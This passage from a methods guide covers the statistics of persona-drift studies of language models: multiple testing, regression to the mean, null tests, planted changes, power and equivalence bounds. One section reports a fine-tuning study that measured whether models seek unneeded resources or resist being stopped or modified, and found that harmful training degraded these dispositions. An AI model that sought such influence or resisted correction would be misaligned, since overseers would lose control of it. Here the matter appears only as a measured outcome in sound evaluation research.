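Testing only the average over all 20 probes avoids this problem but can hide drift in a few of them. Suppose one of the five traits falls by 0.5 points and the others stay the same. The overall average falls by 0.1, which is about one standard error in the invented study. The trait's own average also has a standard error of about 0.1, so its 0.5-point fall is about five standard errors. If another trait rises by 0.5 points at the same time, the overall average doesn't change.

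Probes in a real study can differ this much. In six ContextEcho models, Ding and colleagues found a gap of only 0.09 for identity questions but 0.63 for questions about the relationship with the user. The average over all 25 probes is 0.43, almost five times the gap for identity questions.

Medical trials face the same conflict. Reporting guidelines ask for one primary outcome, but Watson and colleagues point out that a single outcome cannot describe a programme that targets several health conditions. One solution, which the US Food and Drug Administration accepts, is gatekeeping: researchers test a second outcome only if the first is significant, and then need no correction between the two. For a drift study, a workable order is:

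1. Run one primary test, chosen in advance. If the team expects a general decline, this can be the average change over all probes from the first checkpoint to the last. If traits might move in opposite directions, the test should use the largest change in any trait, with a threshold from permuted conversations.
2. If the primary test is significant, test the traits separately, with Holm's method or the stepwise permutation test.
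3. Search single probes, checkpoints and scoring rules freely, but report how many tests this involved and treat the results as candidates.
4. Test the best candidates on fresh data, with a correction only for the number of candidates.

If a team uses the average as its gate and the average does not change, it can't claim drift in a single trait from the same data, even if that trait's p-value is tiny.

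### Why effects found by searching shrink

If no probe has changed and the estimated changes have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the largest drop among 20 probes will still average 0.19 points. In new conversations, the same probe will show no change on average, because its original drop was only sampling error. Choosing a probe based on its results is enough to cause this regression to the mean, even without misconduct or a significance test.

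Selecting effects by significance also makes real ones look too large. Gelman (2016), in *Bayesian inference completely solves the multiple comparisons problem*, simulated a million comparisons in which the standard deviation was 0.5 for the true effects and 1 for the noise. About 7 percent were significant. Among these, the estimates averaged 2.45 in size and the true effects 0.56, and 14 percent of the estimates had the wrong sign. Pooling corrected this almost completely in the simulation, which assumed the true distribution of effects. Gelman notes that this correction isn't guaranteed when the assumed distribution is wrong.

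ContextEcho reports its largest gap for Kimi K2.6 at a single position. That gap may be real, but the noisiest measurement is the most likely to show the largest gap by chance.

Regression to the mean can also make a useless remedy look effective. If a team adds a persona reminder to the conversations with the most extreme drift scores, those scores will tend to recover even if the reminder does nothing, because part of each extreme score was noise. To measure the reminder's effect, the team should select all conversations whose scores pass a threshold, add the reminder to a random half of them, and compare the later scores of the two halves.

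Fresh data for a drift study has to come from new conversations, because more answers from the same 12 transcripts would share whatever peculiarities may have made the probe stand out. Ding and colleagues found a gap of 0.63 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in their main session, then gaps of 0.37 (p = .017) and 0.62 (p < .001) in two other sessions. These p-values are probably too small because they were calculated as if the 60 measurements within a session were independent, but both gaps are in the same direction as the first.

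Researchers can rerun a model at will, so readers can't tell how many attempts came before the published one. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose registering the full procedure and then running it on the first suitable model released after that. They tested this on two tasks with no true effect. Models looked for AI-written text in peer reviews from 2020 and judged which of two ordinary days in a food diary had fewer calories. Across 20 models and 11 combinations of prompt and settings, a false effect found with one model did not appear in the next in 73.9 percent of cases for the reviews and 72.7 percent for the diaries. In the preregistered test, six of seven false effects disappeared.

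Many of the diary effects were probably luck. A false effect there required only 53 percent of about 100 answers to favour the second day, and a fair coin flipped 100 times lands heads at least that often in 31 percent of runs. Roughly a quarter of the false effects did carry over, which illustrates that models can share a bias. Such a bias would keep appearing however many times the test was repeated with the same prompt.

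Testing another model is the right way to check a claim about persona drift in language models in general. It can't settle a claim about one particular model, because models differ so much in how far they drift. For that, the team needs new conversations with the same model version, generated from user scripts that weren't used in the search.

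## Checking the procedure on an unchanged model and stating what it could miss

Thomas and colleagues could count false effects because they chose tasks with no real effect to find. A team studying drift can do the same by running its whole procedure on an unchanged model. This null test measures how often the procedure reports drift when there is none. As a positive control, the team can also plant a change of known size and check whether the procedure detects it. A power calculation then gives the smallest change the study would probably have detected.

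### Comparing an unchanged model with itself

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, included a null test in a study of how compression and other speed-ups affect a model's answers. Kaplan sampled the unmodified model twice for each of 220 prompts and had a judge model rate every answer from 1 to 7. Both samples come from the same distribution, so their expected difference is zero, however biased the judge is. The measured difference was −0.05 points, with a 95 percent interval from −0.18 to +0.08.

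A null test for a claim about conversations has to use new conversations as well as new answers. Suppose the invented team wrongly treats all 60 resamples in a group of 12 conversations as independent. If it draws two sets of answers from the same 12 transcripts, each conversation's peculiarities appear in both sets and cancel out, so the faulty analysis will almost never report a difference. If it compares two groups of 12 separate control conversations, the analysis assumes a standard error of 0.062 for the difference when the true value is 0.126, so it will report drift in about a third of cases.

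1. Generate 24 control conversations with the same kind of script, settings and checkpoints as in the study, and score all the answers.
2. Deal the conversations at random into two groups of 12 and label one of them "studied".
3. Run the complete analysis, including exclusions, the choice of probes and the correction for multiple tests.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a thousand times and count how often the analysis reports drift.

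The share should be close to 5 percent. If the analysis is a permutation test over conversations, these splits give 5 percent by construction, so the check can reveal only programming errors. The team should compare the two groups at the same turn, because control conversations can change over time, as Şenol found with dialogues meant to be stable.

A few comparisons between samples from an unchanged model are weak evidence that a test rarely raises false alarms. In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) split the texts from each of five models into halves and found no significant difference between the two halves for any model. With only five comparisons, the upper confidence limit on the false-alarm rate is still 45 percent.

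Null tests can also expose errors in standard methods. Helm and Priebe (2026), in *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, had language models play shoppers and say whether they would buy the product described in a message. They split 50 paraphrases of a message about sneakers into two halves and tested whether the shoppers preferred one half. Both halves described the same product, yet in some configurations two standard paired tests found a significant preference more than 80 percent of the time. These tests treat the shoppers as independent, but an appealing paraphrase makes many of them more likely to say they would buy. Adding shoppers made the problem worse. A permutation test that treats each paraphrase as the unit kept the false alarm rate at or below about 5 percent.

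If a study searches for the most interesting result, the null test has to include the search. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) does this for a method that looks for types of question on which a model makes unusually many errors. The researchers shuffled the errors among the questions 50,000 times and repeated the search each time, so any pattern it found was false. On one benchmark, with one setting, the search reported a false pattern in 22.6 percent of runs, and in 8.4 percent a false pattern also passed a check on held-out questions. A stricter setting lowered these figures to 9.8 and 3.7 percent.

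Sampling an unmodified model twice does not test the software that produces the condition being studied. To test it, Kaplan included speculative decoding, in which a faster model proposes tokens and the full model accepts or replaces them. Under the strict acceptance rule, the output provably has the same distribution as the full model's, so a difference points to faulty software. Kaplan found two defects this way that would otherwise have looked like changes in quality. The check also showed a small difference of −0.14 points on Llama 3.1 8B (95 percent interval −0.27 to −0.01), which Kaplan could not explain. A conversation study could send turn-0 contexts through the code that prepares turn-50 contexts, without adding any turns. The answers should then differ from the original ones only by sampling noise.

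### Planting a change of known size

A procedure that never reports drift will pass every null test, so the team also needs a case where it knows drift is present. A simulation with made-up numbers is an easy way to start. Before running any model, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* simulated each main statistic once with no effect and once with an effect of known size. One simulation showed that the simplest comparison would report a spurious difference if the effect of further training levelled off, so the paper used a different comparison.

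A simulation can't test the probes or the scorer. For that, the team can mix in answers from a deliberately altered persona.

1. Write a second system prompt that changes the trait under study, for example by making a warm persona reserved.
2. At turn 50 of each control conversation, draw one set of answers with the original prompt and another with the altered prompt, using the same transcript.
3. Score the two sets separately, without telling the scorer which is which. Suppose they average 3.6 and 2.6.
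4. In one group of 12 conversations, replace a random 10, 20, 35 or 50 percent of the original answers with altered ones.
5. Run the complete analysis many times for each percentage and record how often it reports drift.

The planted change equals the share of altered answers times the difference between the unmixed sets. Replacing 20 percent of the answers therefore lowers the average by 0.20 points. Step 3 matters because a scorer can miss part of a change. If it recognised only 77 percent of out-of-character answers and made no other errors, a mixture in which 20 percent of answers were out of character would appear to have about 15 percent.

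Dima and colleagues built mixtures like this from two older OpenAI models. In sets of 22,000 texts, they replaced a small percentage of one model's texts with the other's and tested whether the distribution of a text score had changed. The test missed a change of 1 percentage point in the mixture but detected changes of 4 and 5 points.

These results probably overstate the test's sensitivity, because the compared sets seem to have shared most of their texts. On the test's scale from 0 to 1, the two models were 0.365 apart, and the 4-point change gave a distance of 0.015, almost exactly 0.04 × 0.365. The 1-point change gave only 0.003, although two separately generated sets of this size would typically differ by about 0.008 from sampling noise alone. A positive control needs newly drawn answers on both sides, because shared answers remove the noise that makes real drift hard to detect.

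Mixtures also don't test whether the procedure can detect a slight change in every answer, because each answer comes entirely from one persona or the other. Real drift may take this form, and a coarse rating scale may miss it. Altered prompts of different strengths, such as "slightly reserved" and "very reserved", can test whether the procedure detects such changes.

The team can check a method for dating the onset by starting the mixing at a random turn. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) does this for data streams. It draws a new onset for each trial, keeps it away from both ends of the series, and makes the change either abrupt or gradual. It also shuffles the data first, which a conversation study should not do because shuffling destroys the correlation between turns.

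The team should write down its predictions before it runs the control. Kaplan included two speed-ups that had lowered quality by 0.59 and 1.05 points in earlier measurements. This time they lowered it by 1.07 and 1.67 points, so the earlier results predicted the direction and order of the losses but underestimated their sizes. The new run used random sampling and added harder problems, so a sensitivity measured under one set of conditions may not hold under another.

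### The smallest drift a study can detect

The power of a study is the probability that it detects a true change of a given size. The minimum detectable drift is the change for which the power reaches a chosen level, usually 80 percent. It follows from the standard error of the estimated change, SE, by the same reasoning as the smallest drop that a live monitor can detect. An estimate is significant at the 5 percent level if it lies at least 1.96 SE from zero, and the true change has to be another 0.84 SE larger for 80 percent of estimates to get that far:

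minimum detectable drift = (1.96 + 0.84) × SE = 2.8 × SE

*MedHELM* (2025), a collection of medical tests for language models, uses this formula with the standard error written as σ/√n. For 90 percent power, the factor is 3.24 instead of 2.8.

The invented study compares the change in 12 studied conversations with the change in 12 control conversations. The difference has a standard error of 0.126, so the minimum detectable drift is 0.35 points. That minimum rises to about 0.37 if we account for the team estimating the spread from only 24 conversations. The table shows the approximate power for drifts of other sizes.

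| True additional change | Altered answers needed to plant it | Power with 12 conversations per group | Power with 38 per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.10 | 10% | 12% | 29% |
| 0.20 | 20% | 36% | 81% |
| 0.35 | 35% | 79% | over 99% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 98% | over 99% |

The positive control should give roughly these detection rates. If the test detects a planted change of 0.35 points only half the time, the standard error is too small or the scorer misses part of the change. The rates assume that all the conversations shift by about the same amount. If an average shift of 0.20 points comes from one conversation in five changing by a full point, a test with 12 conversations per group will detect it only about 21 percent of the time.

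The number of conversations per group needed for a change δ is

n = 2 × 2.8² × V/δ²

where V is the variance of one conversation's average change, 0.095 in the invented study. For δ = 0.20, this gives 37.2, so the team needs 38 conversations in each group, about three times as many as it has. Unlimited resampling within the existing conversations would lower the minimum detectable drift only from 0.35 to 0.34. Resampling helps more when answers to the same question vary a lot. In an example in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference between two models from 13.2 to 7.5 percent.

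Changes in rare answers take far larger samples to detect. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a rate of 0.4 percent from 0.9 percent takes about 4,000 independent replies from each model.

The minimum detectable drift describes the study design and is not a threshold for significance. In the invented study, an estimate of about 0.26 would be significant even though it is below the minimum detectable drift. The power calculation should use a change that would matter to the team, because power calculated from the observed change only restates the p-value.

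### When the result is not significant

In the invented example, scores fell by 0.20 points more in the studied conversations than in the controls, with a p-value of about .13. The team can't conclude that the persona was stable, because with 12 conversations per group it would miss a true additional drop of 0.20 about two-thirds of the time.

Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, explain that a non-significant result can mean either that there is no meaningful difference or that the data are too few or too noisy to reveal one. Researchers often mistake such a result for evidence of no effect. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, and almost all of them relied on a non-significant result. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) reports a commitment, made before the study, not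 to treat a failure to find a difference as equivalence.

No test can show that a change is exactly zero, but the two one-sided tests procedure can show that it is smaller than a chosen bound. The team picks the smallest change that would matter, Δ, and tests two hypotheses: that the true change is −Δ or lower, and that it is +Δ or higher. With an estimated change D, the test statistics are

t(lower) = (D + Δ)/SE

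t(upper) = (D − Δ)/SE

If the team can reject both hypotheses at the 5 percent level, it may conclude that the change lies between −Δ and +Δ. Suppose Δ is 0.20. The invented study has D = −0.20 and SE = 0.126, so t(upper) is −3.2 and the team can reject an increase of 0.20 or more (p = .002). But t(lower) is 0 (p = .50), so the team can't reject a decrease of 0.20 or more.

Checking whether the 90 percent confidence interval lies entirely between the bounds gives the same decision. The interval is 90 percent because each of the two tests allows a 5 percent error at one end. The table gives four possible results for bounds of ±0.20.

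| Conversations per group | Estimated change | 90% interval | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | −0.20 | −0.42 to 0.02 | −0.46 to 0.06 | Undecided |
| 60 | −0.02 | −0.11 to 0.07 | −0.13 to 0.09 | No drift large enough to matter |
| 150 | −0.08 | −0.14 to −0.02 | −0.15 to −0.01 | Real drift, but too small to matter |
| 38 | −0.45 | −0.57 to −0.33 | −0.59 to −0.31 | Drift large enough to matter |

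With 150 conversations per group, the drift is statistically significant but too small to matter by the team's own standard. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, has real examples. Four of 12 models performed significantly differently in the two languages, but by at most 4.8 percentage points, well within the chosen bound of 10.

Showing equivalence takes slightly more data than detecting a change of the same size. By Lakens's formula, the team needs 41 conversations per group for an 80 percent chance of showing that the change is within ±0.20, and 163 for ±0.10. These numbers assume that the true change is zero. If it is 0.10, showing that it lies within ±0.20 takes about 118 per group. With 12 per group, the 90 percent interval typically extends 0.22 points to either side of the estimate, which is too wide to fit within ±0.20 even if the estimated change is zero.

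### Choosing the bound beforehand

The team has to choose the bound before seeing the data, or it could pick one just wide enough to contain its interval. Ideally, the bound is based on how much drift would matter in practice. If the assigned persona and the model's default differ by one point on the probes, the team might decide that losing a fifth of that difference would matter, which gives a bound of ±0.20.

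*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses this reasoning to treat eight high-scoring models as equivalent. The gap between them and the next group was 30 to 48 percentage points, so the researchers considered a difference of 5 points within the group negligible. They repeated the test with bounds of 3 and 7 points, which shows how much the conclusion depends on the choice of bound.

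Some researchers base the bound on noise instead. *Entropy in Conversational AI* registered a bound of 0.02 for its consistency score, about twice the standard deviation between pilot sequences. That makes the bound hard to adjust afterwards, but a noisier measure would get a larger bound, regardless of how much drift users would notice.

When there is no theoretical or practical reason for a particular bound, Lakens suggests setting it at the smallest effect that the available resources can reliably detect. Such a bound shows what size of change the study can rule out, but not whether smaller changes matter. Lakens also warns that a bound set in standard deviations can correspond to different raw differences in different studies, so a drift study should set its bound in rating points.

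### Kaplan's study of drift from fine-tuning

Kaplan (October 2026) applied the checks from the previous month's study of speed-ups to changes in a model's dispositions. The drift came from fine-tuning, further training that alters the model itself, whereas a conversation changes only its input. The study tested Qwen3.5-9B, which can go through a step-by-step reasoning phase before answering, and Llama 3.1 8B, which has no such phase.

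One set of 30 questions, each in six wordings, tested for self-interest by checking whether the model declines resources or influence that its task doesn't need. Another 30, also in six wordings, tested whether it accepts being stopped or modified by its operator. Another 35 single requests tested whether it refuses to help with clear harm. Another language model classified each reply as acceptable or not, and Kaplan reported the change in the share of acceptable replies.

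For the null test, each model version answered every probe twice. The 95 percent interval for the difference between the two sets of answers excluded zero in 2 of 40 comparisons on self-interest, 1 of 40 on accepting modification and none of 40 on harmful requests. Two in 40 matches the expected 5 percent, but with only 40 comparisons the true rate could plausibly be between about 1 and 17 percent. The scorer accounted for only 2 to 16 percent of the variability in the self-interest comparisons, and most of the rest came from the models' sampling. Adding questions would therefore have improved precision far more than using a better scorer.

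As a positive control, Kaplan trained the models on 6,000 answers to medical questions and varied the share of subtly harmful advice. The table gives the change in acceptable self-interest answers, in percentage points, compared with the same model trained only on correct advice.

| Harmful share | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
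| Qwen, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Llama | – | – | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |

A dose of 75 percent produced no detectable change with reasoning on, and the 90 percent interval lay within ±3 points. The same model had fallen by 30 points with reasoning off, so an equivalence result holds only for the settings the team tested.

The example also shows that a small minimum detectable drift doesn't make a test sensitive to the cause under study. The minimum was about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning on, and 6.5 to 11 points for Qwen with reasoning off and for Llama. It was lower with reasoning on because the model gave the acceptable answer about 95 percent of the time, which left little room for random variation. But reasoning also kept most of the learned change out of the model's answers.

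The null test also missed variation between server instances, because both samples in each comparison came from the same server. The unmodified Qwen scored 2.8 points lower on a later instance than on the first. Kaplan therefore warns against reading differences of up to about 3 points between instances as drift. Most of the comparisons with reasoning on were between instances, so their real minimum detectable drift is larger than the published one.

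A preliminary run covered seven dispositions with few questions on each. Training entirely on harmful advice lowered acceptable self-interest answers by about 18 points, while the overall average hardly moved. Kaplan selected self-interest for the main study partly because of this large effect. With new questions, the drop was 12 points. Some shrinkage is normal when an effect is selected partly for its size, and the preliminary interval, from about 7 to 30 points, included 12.

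In the experiment closest to a conversation, Kaplan used Qwen without fine-tuning it and placed 100 medical exchanges before each probe, written as if Qwen had given the answers itself. When all 100 answers were harmful, the share of acceptable self-interest answers was 0.9 percentage points higher than when all were correct (90 percent interval −0.6 to 2.5). The model also gave no harmful answers to the 194 new medical questions it answered.

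That is good evidence against a large change in the answers the model completed. But after the harmful examples, it ran out of tokens before answering 55 of 790 probes, compared with none after the correct examples. If these failures were spread evenly over the three sets of questions, counting them as unacceptable would lower the self-interest score by about 7 points, well outside the interval. Reasoning was also on throughout, and the fine-tuning results show that this can hide a change, so a test with reasoning off would be more informative. The exchanges were written in advance and all on one topic, so the result may not extend to real conversations in which a user reacts to the model.

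The null test, doses, power calculation and equivalence bounds also work for conversations, but the intervals must be calculated from separate conversations, not by resampling questions as Kaplan did. A neutral conversation replaces training on correct advice.

Kaplan calculated the minimum detectable drift, the noise shares and the equivalence bounds only after the experiments, and acknowledges this. But in the study of speed-ups, Kaplan set the bound of 0.3 rating points before the run.

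### A reporting checklist

A report on persona drift should state:

- whether the claim concerns particular transcripts, a type of conversation or models in general, and how many independent units support it
- the comparison context, and how it differs from the studied one
- the model version, provider, settings and dates, and whether the team mixed the order of requests
- the probes with all their wordings, the number of answers at each checkpoint and the share of unusable ones
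- the scorer, its instructions and its agreement with itself on the same replies
- the drift score, its average value without drift, and the estimated change with its confidence interval
- every test in the family, including those with uninteresting results
- the number of null comparisons, the number of false alarms, and the sources of variation that the null test covered
- the planted changes in the positive control and how often the procedure detected each
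- the minimum detectable drift, and the equivalence bound with the reason for it
- which of these decisions the team made before it saw the data
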